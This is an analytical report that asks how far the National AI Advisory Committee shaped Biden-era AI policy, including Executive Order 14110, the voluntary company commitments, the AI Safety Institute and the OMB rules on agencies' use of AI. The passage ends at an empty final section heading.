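# The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's influence on federal AI policy under Biden

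## What was the committee, and what could it do?

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the U.S. president on AI. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also set up a federal program of AI research, training and coordination. The committee first met in May 2022, under President Joe Biden, and did most of its work during his term.

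Starting in July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House on safety, security and transparency. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies across the government tasks related to AI. On March 28, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, told them how to govern their own use of AI. Two months later, the committee (NAIAC) claimed some credit for these policies in its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), writing that the order and other recent actions had "fulfilled and operationalized many priorities" from its first report. Under the heading "Adoptions to Date", the report paired the committee's recommendations with passages from the order.

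Such pairs show only that a policy resembles an earlier recommendation. The recommendation influenced the policy if, without it, the policy would have been absent, later or different. The committee's legal position and working methods help show how likely that was.

### Legal basis

Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the secretary of commerce sets up the committee and appoints its members after consulting the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the heads of four departments (State, Justice, Energy and Defense) and the country's intelligence director. The members advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates the Initiative from within the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

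The statute lists 13 topics for the committee's advice. Some are broad, such as US competitiveness, the effect of AI on workers, legal accountability, and the state of the science "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". But seven concern the Initiative itself, including its progress, funding, management and strategic plan. Congress seems to have had in mind something closer to a review board for a research program than a source of ideas for executive orders, though the broad topics allowed for both.

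The committee must also report to the president and ten committees of Congress. The first report was due within a year of January 1, 2021, and later ones at least every three years. The first deadline passed before the committee had any members. The Commerce Department announced the committee only on September 8, 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), and named the first members in April 2022.

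### Did anyone have to follow the advice, or answer it?

Nobody had to follow it. The committee operates under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside panels that advise the government. Under that law, now the chapter of the U.S. Code on *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), only the president or a federal officer can decide what to do about a panel's recommendations. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in September 2024, likewise has the committee working "solely as an advisory body". (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that looks after the committee.)

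It is less clear whether anyone had to reply to the committee. Neither its own statute nor its charter requires a reply, but the 1972 law does require one for "Presidential" advisory committees. Within a year of receiving a public report from such a committee, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The law defines a presidential committee as one "that advises the President", and the NAIAC fits that wording.

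Congressional Research Service analysts Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) use the term more narrowly in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, reserving "presidential" for panels that a president created by directive. They treat panels created by statute as a separate class, and say there is no similar duty to reply to committees outside the presidential class. On that reading, nobody owed the NAIAC a reply. The charter weakly supports this interpretation. Its term runs from the day it was filed with the congressional committees that oversee the Commerce Department, and the 1972 law requires that filing for non-presidential panels.

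Even on the broader reading, the reply goes to Congress and may reject a recommendation and explain why. An official answer to each recommendation would still help in measuring the committee's influence, because it would record what the administration did with the recommendation and why. Where no such answer exists, the evidence has to come from dates, wording and stray remarks by officials.

### Members, staff and procedure

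The Commerce Department named 27 members to the committee on April 14, 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists twelve from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Anthropic. Seven came from universities and six from nonprofits and foundations. The AFL-CIO, a labor federation, and BSA, a trade association for software companies, had one member each. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI was chair, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves predicted that the committee's recommendations would be "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come". Membership fell to 26 by the first report and 23 by the second.

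Under the 2024 charter, the committee's members receive travel expenses but no pay. NIST spends roughly $750,000 a year on the committee, plus the time of two full-time staff. A NIST official calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The committee sends its reports to the president through the commerce secretary.

For the first year, the members split into five working groups, on trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness, and international collaboration. Each member sat on two of them, and the full committee then agreed on a common text (NAIAC, *Year 1 Report*, 2023). A text that has to satisfy both the AFL-CIO and Amazon will probably favor proposals that already have wide support. This makes the advice easier for an administration to accept, but it is also harder to show that any given idea reached the administration through the committee.

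During the first year, the working groups also took briefings from the White House, the National Science Foundation and five federal departments, including Commerce and Justice. The report's acknowledgments include Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office. Officials could therefore have heard the committee's thinking well before it published anything, and the committee could have recommended things that officials had just told it they were planning.

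The statute also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, to advise on bias (including in facial recognition), data security, legal standards, and ways for agencies to adopt AI without abuse. Under the statute, the subcommittee advises the president, but the charter requires its advice to go through the full committee first. Its ten members included an assistant police chief from Miami, an executive from the data company Palantir and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. The department did not settle the membership until April 2023, so the committee's first report left out criminal justice. The full committee welcomed the subcommittee at a public meeting in October 2023, the same month Biden signed his order, so the subcommittee's advice had very little time to shape the order.

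After its first report, the committee reorganized around nine areas, including generative AI, government procurement and "Rights-Respecting AI". It also sped up its work, holding public sessions nearly every month and publishing short findings and recommendations as well as annual reports. Much of this output came late in Biden's term. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists papers on AI safety and on AI in science from May 2024, and one on field tests of police AI tools from September 2024. These papers came too late to have influenced the executive order or OMB's instructions of March 2024.

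### The Year 1 report

The claim of adoption therefore rests mainly on the first report, which has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Senior AI posts, coordination across government, use of NIST's guidance on managing AI risk |
| Leadership in research and development | 3 | 3 | Shared computing and data for researchers, research on AI's social effects |
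| Supporting the workforce and providing opportunity | 2 | 6 | Labor market data, AI training and hiring in government, immigration |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Alliances, diplomacy, joint research, AI for climate work |

Some of the recommendations call for new posts or institutions. Others ask the government to fund, staff or continue something it already had, and one recommended action is to "continue implementing congressional mandates and executive orders on AI". If an agency then continues its existing work, its actions will match that recommendation almost automatically.

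The committee had a draft of this report in April 2023, and the final text is dated May 2023. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* announced its delivery to the president on June 22. In that announcement, Graves said he looked forward to "considering the committee's recommendations", which did not commit the department to anything. The choice of date matters little when judging the report's influence on the executive order, which came four months after the announcement. It matters more for the companies' commitments, since they followed the announcement by only about a month.

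### Five tests of influence

Five questions help to separate influence from a match.

1. **Did the advice come first?** A recommendation cannot cause a decision that officials have already taken. The date of the decision matters here more than the date of signature, and on the committee's side the April draft matters more than the June announcement.
2. **Was it specific?** If the committee proposed an unusual feature and the same feature turns up in the policy, coincidence becomes less likely. A call for more international cooperation would fit almost anything.
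3. **Did others propose the same thing?** Congress, agencies, companies, think tanks and the earlier National Security Commission on AI, which gave its final report in March 2021, were all sources of ideas. The more of them pressed for a measure, the less the committee's voice is likely to have added.
4. **Did officials credit it?** A statement by the people who wrote a policy counts for more than a statement by the committee. This evidence is weak in both directions, since officials hand out polite thanks and also borrow ideas without acknowledgment.
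5. **Would the policy probably have happened anyway?** Here the things to look for are laws that already required it, drafts already under way, and pressure from elsewhere. This question comes closest to the meaning of influence, and the answers to the other four are mostly evidence for it.

An action can match an earlier recommendation without being influenced by it. In an invented example, a residents' panel recommends in May that the town council paint a crosswalk outside the elementary school, and the council paints one there in October. But two parents' groups had asked for the same crosswalk, the council's minutes never mention the panel, and a state law from the year before required the town to mark a crossing at every school by December. The panel can truthfully list the crosswalk among its recommendations that were carried out, although the council would have painted it on the same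 day even if the panel had never met.

### After Biden

Late in 2024 the committee formed a working group to prepare advice for Donald Trump's incoming administration. *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, a draft from January 2025, covers ten areas, including the workforce, education, health, small business and law enforcement. NAIAC sought common ground with the new administration, using footnotes to link its priorities to Trump's first-term orders and budgets. The members also asked to meet the new officials. The draft misdates the committee's founding law, saying Trump signed it on December 20, 2019, more than a year before it was enacted.

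In the draft, the committee asked Trump to "fully staff and resource" the National AI Initiative Office and to fill other senior AI posts. It had made much the same request of Biden in 2023, when it called for funding the office and filling vacant posts, so its members evidently thought the work was unfinished.

By March 2025 the committee had voted to finalize its transition recommendations, Nextgov/FCW reported in *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new* (2025). The recommendations were to go to NIST and the commerce secretary, and then to the White House. Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 in January.

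The committee has been quiet since, at least in public. In *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, still counted it among ten federal groups that oversee or advise on AI. An undated NIST bulletin seeks nominations for the committee and its law enforcement subcommittee. The bulletin must date from July 2025 or later, because it mentions America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued that month, as a source of topics members may have to advise on.

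The most recent record of the committee is NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on July 22, 2026. The page lists no scheduled meetings, although the charter provides for at least two a year. It has no list of members, only an address from which to request one, but it still includes a call for nominations. The committee appears to be dormant or between memberships. This does not mean it has been abolished. Congress exempted it from the rule that ends most advisory panels after two years, and its 2024 charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it sooner.

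## Did it shape the companies' voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110?

### The voluntary commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the White House to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft. They also promised to give outsiders a way to report security flaws, put watermarks or similar labels on AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and research risks to society. Eight more companies, including IBM, NVIDIA and Salesforce, joined in September.

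The White House dealt with the companies directly. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Less is public about who worked out the wording of the commitments over the next eleven weeks, and there is no known account of the committee taking part.

None of the 24 actions NAIAC recommended in its Year 1 report was to seek commitments like these. The closest was for the government to encourage private companies to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, through training, procurement rules and conditions on federal funding. NAIAC also did not claim credit for the commitments in its 2024 list of adopted recommendations. The list mentions them only in a quotation from the executive order, in which Biden told the secretary of state to encourage allies to support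 similar commitments.

The committee's calendar also makes a hidden role less likely. Between the release of its report and the announcement of the commitments on July 21, its outside speakers talked about civil rights, education, immigration, labor and trade. It held its first listed session on open-source generative AI on August 3. In October, three months after the commitments, it recommended that the government encourage some companies to assess the risks of their generative AI voluntarily. Any influence probably ran from the White House to the committee.

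Four of the seven companies that signed in July had an employee on the committee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. So did IBM, NVIDIA and Salesforce, which signed in September. This overlap is weak evidence that the committee shaped the commitments. The White House wanted these companies because they built or supplied leading AI systems, and it would have called them even if the committee had never existed. OpenAI, Meta and Inflection made the same commitments with nobody on the committee. Jack Clark was both a committee member and a co-founder of Anthropic. If he suggested something to the White House on Anthropic's behalf, that would be the company's influence, unless the idea had come out of the committee's work.

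### The committee's claims about the order

The committee has a stronger case for having shaped Executive Order 14110, at least on paper. Eight of the nine entries on its "Adoptions to Date" list concern recommendations that the full committee had agreed on. The ninth concerns an addendum to the Year 1 report, in which four members argued for protecting people's rights, including workers' rights. In a one-page summary of its impact, NAIAC left out the ninth and listed the other eight under the statement that the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations".

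NIST (2024) used nearly the same sentence in slides from June of that year. The slides are weak evidence of official credit, because NIST runs the committee, seems to have borrowed the committee's wording, and did not write the order.

In November 2023 the committee also published a statement strongly supporting the order, but this support doesn't show that anyone in the White House had read the committee's report.

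An official count of recommendations carried out would not show whether the committee shaped the commitments or the order. The General Services Administration keeps a public database of advisory committees, with agencies' estimates of how much of each committee's advice they have put into effect. The estimate for this committee would come from the Commerce Department and would include any action that matched a recommendation, regardless of who had the idea first. The committee and NIST have claimed that "many" recommendations were carried out, without giving a percentage.

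Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), does not mention the committee. It does cite NIST's framework, the White House science office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, earlier executive orders, an Education Department report and the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

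Biden also gave new work to other advisers. He asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI in research, and had the Defense Department commission a study of biological risks from the National Academies. He created a new advisory board on AI safety and security at the Department of Homeland Security, and had three transportation committees advise on AI in their field. The NAIAC got no assignment. It may still have had influence, but the case for that has to rest on how closely its requests match the results.

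### Comparing the requests with the order

The committee had asked for an Emerging Technology Council, suggesting the vice president as chair, to coordinate technology policy across the government and give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security. Biden instead created the White House AI Council, which covered only AI, and made his deputy chief of staff for policy, then Bruce Reed, its chair. The vice president's chief of staff got a seat, but the vice president did not. The council included all ten cabinet departments on the committee's suggested list, but it also included four of the five cabinet departments not on the list, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of the committee's influence.

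The idea of a coordinating council was also already in circulation. In a footnote, NAIAC credited the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, two proposals in Congress and a 2022 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The order also gave deadlines to dozens of officials, and someone had to keep track of those deadlines. The committee may have strengthened the case for a council somewhat, but one of some kind was likely anyway.

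The committee's recommendation on the NIST framework was unusually specific. It called for an executive order directing at least three agencies to try out the framework and report on the experience within a year, after which OMB or another office would review the results. Executive Order 14110 contains no such pilot.

Biden did use the framework in other ways. He told NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI, and told Homeland Security to work it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure owners. He also had OMB draw on it when setting minimum practices for agencies. NAIAC summarized these instructions as a call for agencies, including Homeland Security and Commerce, to "adopt" the framework. That overstates how closely the order matched the committee's recommendation, since Homeland Security's task concerned guidelines for infrastructure owners and Commerce's was to write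 more guidance. In some respects, though, the order went further than the committee had asked, as it had officials work toward making the infrastructure guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory.

Congress had ordered the framework, and NIST had published it in January 2023 after long consultation, so it was the obvious document for the drafters to build on even without the committee's advice.

The committee had asked the White House to carry out the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) task force's plan, published in January 2023. In the order, Biden gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". This closely matches the committee's request but is poor evidence of its influence, because the committee was endorsing the task force's plan and Biden credited the task force. At most, the endorsement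 helped keep the plan on the agenda.

**Immigration.** The committee wanted lower barriers for foreign technology workers. It complained about the lottery for H-1B work visas, the annual cap of 65,000 (plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees) and the backlog for permanent residence, but it proposed no particular change. Biden's instructions were far more detailed, covering faster visa appointments, visa renewal inside the United States, clearer routes for people of "extraordinary ability" and startup founders, and a review of the list of occupations with too few American workers. These details must have come from somewhere other than the Year 1 report. At least one measure was already in progress, since Biden told Homeland Security to "continue" revising the H-1B rules. The caps and country quotas, the committee's most concrete complaints, are set by statute and did not change.

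One entry on federal hiring in the committee's list covers a proposed digital service academy, a network of participating colleges, new career fields, training for current staff and more support for existing technology fellowships. The passage quoted beside it directs officials to identify priority areas for AI talent and faster ways to hire. The passage shares the entry's general aim but includes almost none of its specific proposals.

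Other parts of the order are better evidence of the committee's influence than the passage it chose. The committee had asked Biden to strengthen the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellowship, and the order told both to plan a rapid recruitment of AI specialists. The order also told agencies to train nontechnical staff, as the committee had urged. But the Digital Service and the fellowship already existed, and any White House in a hurry to hire technologists would probably have turned to them.

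On international work, the committee had asked for deeper alliances, more money for two State Department offices, translations and workshops to spread NIST's framework abroad, and a multilateral research institute. Biden told the State Department to expand its work with allies and to lead efforts toward an international framework for managing AI's risks. Those instructions would fit almost any advice on AI diplomacy. An instruction to publish a handbook that applies the NIST framework to conditions in other countries is a closer match, though the committee did not quote it.

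On climate, the committee had wanted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the State Department to set up an international coalition. Biden instead told the Energy Department to expand partnerships, including those with foreign allies, to build AI models for science, energy and national security. He mentioned climate risk as one of several uses.

The remaining pair, on Chief AI Officers, belongs with OMB's rules for agencies, as do the protections for rights and safety.

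The order is more than 40 pages long, so resemblances are easy to find. The committee could have claimed another one that it left out. It had proposed a task force, including the Small Business Administration, to help smaller organizations use AI responsibly, and Biden told that agency to favor funding for plans to create institutes that would give small businesses technical help with AI. These two are about as close as several of the pairs on the list.

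### Requests the order did not meet

The list of adoptions includes only successes. The order omits several of the committee's other requests, and parts of those the committee counted as adopted.

| Request in the Year 1 report | Closest thing in the order |
|---|---|
| A Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government | No such post; the AI Council and OMB coordinate the agencies |
| A digital service academy, with a first class of 500 students | Faster hiring and more staff training, but no school |
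| An observatory to measure progress in AI worldwide | A method for tracking agencies' own adoption of AI |
| Fuller funding for NIST's AI work | Many new tasks for NIST, but no money |
| At least six permanent staff for the National AI Initiative Office | No mention of the office |
| A multilateral research institute, with at least $60 million over five years | A global research agenda, but no institute |
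| At least $4.45 million more for civil rights enforcement at the Justice Department | Coordination among civil rights offices, but no money |

Some of these gaps are weak evidence of what the White House thought of the advice, because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order and a new university would have needed Congress. The order's omission of the National AI Initiative Office, which the committee also advises, is more striking, and Biden gave the coordinating work to others.

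The best test is probably what happened to the three requests the committee itself had tied to an executive order. It said Biden should use an order to start the three-agency pilot, and could use one to create the Chief Responsible AI Officer and to require a senior AI official in each agency. Within six months he signed a very long order on AI, which included only the last of these requests, the agency officials.

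In October 2023, the month Executive Order 14110 was signed, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) called for an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" sponsored by several agencies and modeled on arrangements in cybersecurity. The order includes no such team, perhaps only because its drafting was nearly finished by then.

### What the committee had not asked for

The most novel part of the order, which also affected leading AI companies most directly, has no counterpart in the Year 1 report. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model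 do harmful things. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity.

Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. Other parts of the order covered screening purchases of synthetic DNA, labeling AI-generated content, models whose weights anyone can download, and military and intelligence uses of AI. NAIAC had requested none of these measures in its Year 1 report. The report listed generative AI among the subjects for the committee's second and third years, but the White House was already writing policy by the time the committee got to them.

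The reporting rules had other likely sources. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued for registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers of the most capable models were doing. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, had played a key role in drafting the order, and linked RAND to the reporting rules. His evidence included a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The companies' commitments probably mattered too. In July they had promised to test their models and protect the weights, and three months later Biden required them to tell the government how they had done so.

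The reporting rules closely match the substance of an outside proposal that predates the order, and a journalist has described how an outside organization took part in the drafting. For the eight recommendations on the committee's list, there are earlier proposals and some matches, but no comparable account of anyone using them.

### The AI Safety Institute

The committee also claimed successes that were not on its "Adoptions to Date" list, but the dates contradict one of these claims. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was a new body within NIST for testing advanced AI and developing safety guidance.

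- **May 2023:** In the Year 1 report, the committee asked for more money for NIST, partly to build facilities for testing AI systems. It did not propose an institute.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signed the order. It gave NIST a large amount of work on AI safety but did not mention an institute.
- **November 1, 2023:** The administration announced the institute at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit. The next day NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to support it, describing both as part of its response to the order. A notice in the Federal Register (2023), also dated November 2, said that the consortium's work would start no earlier than December 4.
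- **December 2023:** The committee published its recommendation, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), which referred to the institute by name as something the committee already knew about.
- **May 2024:** In its second annual report, NAIAC summarized the recommendation as a call for the government to "implement a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST". It added a note that the White House had now implemented it.

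NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) dates the institute's launch to November 2023, a month before the committee's recommendation. A reader of the 2024 report, which came out the same month as *AI Safety*, could easily conclude instead that the committee proposed the institute and the White House then created it.

More charitably, "implementation" could also mean staffing, funding and running an institute that had already been announced, and the December advice came early enough to affect those steps. Congress's spending laws for fiscal 2024 did provide $10 million to set up the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. But there is no sign that the committee's paper prompted the money, and the institute, once announced, would have needed funding anyway.

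In the May 2024 paper, the committee gave the institute more distinctive advice. It wanted evaluation standards to cover simpler automated systems as well as the most advanced models, and harm to society as well as technical failures. This advice could in principle have affected the institute's future work, but not the decision to create it, which had been made six months earlier.

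## Did it shape the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI?

### The Chief AI Officer

The committee's recommendation that most closely matched what the Biden administration did was for Chief AI Officers, senior officials responsible for their agencies' use of AI. In its Year 1 report, NAIAC objected that no statute or executive order required agencies to put a senior person in charge of AI. It recommended that Biden sign an executive order telling agencies to designate such an official, with enough authority and staff to do the job. If the order called for Chief AI Officers in particular, NAIAC said, it should also direct OMB to issue a memorandum on how to choose and empower them and how to set up governance bodies.

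In section 10 of Executive Order 14110, Biden directed OMB to issue guidance requiring each agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who would coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks. OMB published a draft on November 1, 2023, two days after the order, and the final memorandum, M-24-10, the following March. In that memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) gave agencies 60 days to name their officers.

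Many of the details are close too. In the table, "large agencies" means the 24 that come under the Chief Financial Officers Act.

| | Year 1 report | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Senior Executive Service, Senior Level or political appointee | Senior Executive Service or similar at large agencies, at least GS-15 elsewhere |
| Who could hold the post | A new officer, or an existing technology or information chief with enough resources and authority | A new officer, or an existing official with significant AI expertise |
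| Duties | Four, on strategy, innovation, compliance and risk, and procurement | 21, on coordination, innovation and risk |
| Agencies covered | At least the cabinet departments and large agencies | Nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators |
| Governance | The officer sets up internal structures | Large agencies must convene a body of senior officials |
| AI strategy | One for each department or agency | One for each large agency |

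Young covered more agencies than the committee had asked for, but did less about resources. Agencies had to find the money in their existing budgets or request more.

The two-step procedure also had a precedent. The committee took it from a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking, which required agencies to name chief data officers, and from the OMB memorandum that then explained the job. Anyone who knew that history might have suggested the same procedure.

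### Where else could the idea have come from?

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, had already required agencies to specify the "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate its implementation. The committee complained that agencies could give this job to junior staff. Biden gave the same responsibilities to the Chief AI Officers, so the new post was partly an existing role at a higher rank. The minimum rank OMB set for these officers is probably the best evidence of the committee's influence, because it fixed a specific problem the committee had already pointed out.

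The committee's Year 1 report relied on an earlier study in arguing for senior leadership. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022 by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford, found that agencies were carrying out earlier AI orders and laws weakly and inconsistently. Ho sat on the committee, and the report's acknowledgments thank Lawrence and Cui. White House officials could have read the study five months before the committee reported. If they learned of it through the committee instead, the committee had some influence, though only by passing on others' findings. There is no public record of how the idea reached them.

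Some agencies also had Chief AI Officers already. The committee acknowledged this in May 2023, when it suggested appointing one at agencies "where one does not yet exist".

In July 2023, between the committee's report and Biden's order, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would have required a Chief AI Officer at each agency and a council to bring these officers together. The senators may have got the idea from the committee, but their bill shows that the idea had support in both parties before Biden acted. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), which Ho also co-wrote, calls the recommendation "widely espoused, bipartisan".

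### OMB had to write rules anyway

Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI well before the committee first met. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required a memorandum covering how agencies buy and use AI, the barriers they face, and how to avoid discrimination. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to do more on appropriate use and privacy, and put into law the existing requirement that agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023, nearly three years after the first act, GAO found that OMB had still not met that act's requirement, although OMB had released a draft of M-24-10 six weeks earlier.

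The committee knew about the backlog and wrote in its Year 1 report that OMB had "taken steps to fulfill outstanding obligations" under past orders and laws. So OMB was apparently doing some of this work before the committee reported. OMB must also have started its draft well before Biden signed the order, since it published the draft two days later.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) is the fullest official explanation of the final memorandum and responds to 208 public comments on the draft. OMB said it moved the deadline for new safeguards from August 1 to December 1, 2024, because many commenters found the first date too early. After complaints about facial recognition, it added the biometric identification of suspects to its list of uses presumed to affect people's rights. It cited the two acts, the order and its older powers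 over information technology as its authority.

OMB did not mention the committee in this reply, but that is only weak evidence against the committee's influence. OMB did not name the commenters either, and the committee's advice on Chief AI Officers would have mattered most before OMB wrote the draft.

OMB would almost certainly have issued a memorandum without the committee, and that memorandum would quite likely still have provided for Chief AI Officers. The committee may have helped make the post more senior.

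### Safeguards for rights and safety

M-24-10 set its strictest requirements for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the likely impact of such systems, test them in real-world conditions, monitor them, and consult the groups they affected. Where practicable, agencies also had to let people opt out and deal with a human instead, with exceptions for work such as criminal investigations. An agency that could not comply by the deadline had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or waiver.

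The committee's claim about rights rests on an addendum by four of its members. *Member Perspective* reproduces it and was published by Data & Society, a research nonprofit whose director, Janet Haven, sat on the committee. The four had wanted the committee to ground its work in a rights-based framework, and they called the report's references to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights "insufficient". They asked for audits, impact assessments, ways to reduce harm and compensate for it, and a privacy law from Congress. They said they were speaking as individuals, not for the committee.

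The full committee did recommend measures similar to some of these safeguards in a passage on how agencies should evaluate AI. It advised agencies to test systems for safety, assess the impact on the people affected, and have processes for redress. But this was a sentence of general advice, with no deadline and no consequence for agencies that ignored it.

A more likely source is the Blueprint, published in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. OMB's safeguards follow most of these closely. The opt-out, perhaps the most unusual safeguard, has a clear counterpart in the Blueprint but none in the members' statement. The four members themselves pointed to the Blueprint as a model, but it was the White House's own document, so the White House already knew about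 it.

### The law enforcement subcommittee's requests

The law enforcement subcommittee gave OMB more precise advice, which the full committee approved in 2024. Two of its February recommendations concerned gaps in the AI inventories.

The first gap in the AI use case inventory was an exception for "sensitive" law enforcement uses. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024) pointed out that the Justice Department's 2022 disclosure listed only one FBI use of AI, a system for analyzing crime tips, although the FBI had been using facial recognition for almost a decade. The committee wanted agencies to withhold only information that would substantially undermine investigations or put people at risk. An agency would have to document each decision to withhold and get its Chief AI Officer's approval.

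The second was an exception for "common commercial products", such as word processors. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) warned that police could also buy facial recognition software and license plate readers commercially. The committee wanted the exception to depend on how an agency used a tool, at least where police use could affect rights or safety.

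OMB moved toward the committee's position on both points in its instructions for that year's inventories, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, dated August 14, 2024. Agencies now had to justify keeping a use secret, and could not keep it secret to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details were sensitive, they had to publish the rest. But OMB tied secrecy to existing disclosure law, a looser limit than the committee's, and did not require the Chief AI Officer's approval. The guidance's wording on embarrassment closely follows President Obama's 2009 order on classified information. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal nonprofit, had also argued against blanket secrecy in a December 2023 comment to OMB, which the committee cited.

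The change on commercial products is better evidence of the committee's influence. OMB's draft had excluded unmodified commercial products that agencies used for routine tasks, according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024). The final version went further than the committee had requested by dropping that exclusion for every agency. Subcommittee member Farhang Heydari had argued for a wider reach, saying in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* that the issue mattered for "all sorts of agencies" whose work affects the public's rights and safety.

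Of all the subcommittee's requests, the one for fuller inventories is the most likely to have made a difference. It was specific, went to the right office, and came six months before the decision. But OMB did not credit the committee, and may have had its own reasons for wanting fuller inventories.

The subcommittee had less success with its other requests:

- **Use policies.** In NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024), the committee asked OMB to make law enforcement agencies write a policy for each high-risk tool, covering who could use it, for what, and how long they could keep the data. Agencies would publish the policy if the tool belonged in the inventory. OMB's August instructions did not ask for such policies.
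- **Usage reports.** In May, NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) called for annual figures on how often agencies used each high-risk tool, for what purpose and at what cost. The committee noted that M-24-10 did not require this. The August instructions did not either.
- **Field testing.** The committee voted unanimously on September 4 to send its law enforcement recommendations to the White House, according to MeriTalk's *NAIAC Law Enforcement Subcommittee*. It wanted OMB to make federal law enforcement agencies test AI tools in the field, following a checklist.

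The committee could only ask OMB to require field testing, so Biometric Update's headline, *Federal law enforcement must now conduct transparent standardized AI field testing*, is misleading. Before the committee voted, OMB had already required real-world testing of high-risk AI in March and, in its August instructions, asked agencies whether they had done it. The committee's checklist would have been new, but OMB does not seem to have adopted it.

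### Buying AI

In its Year 1 report, the committee suggested that OMB could guide agencies to make sure contractors had adopted NIST's risk framework or something similar. It also said procurement deserved more study. The committee's archived web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists an October 2023 recommendation, "AI's Procurement Challenge," and a later one on giving agencies authority and resources for responsible procurement.

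In its September 2024 memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, OMB (2024) told agencies to work together across their own offices and with other agencies, and to manage the risks of the systems they bought. These instructions fit the general aim of the committee's procurement work.

Congress had required OMB to act on AI contracts in the Advancing American AI Act, almost a year before the committee's first procurement paper. Biden's order then set a deadline for doing so of 180 days after M-24-10. In March 2024, OMB also asked the public for ideas in *Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. OMB cited the act, the order and M-24-10 as the basis for its memorandum. The committee could have affected some of the details, but OMB's decision to write the memorandum did not depend on it.

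### What agencies did with the rules

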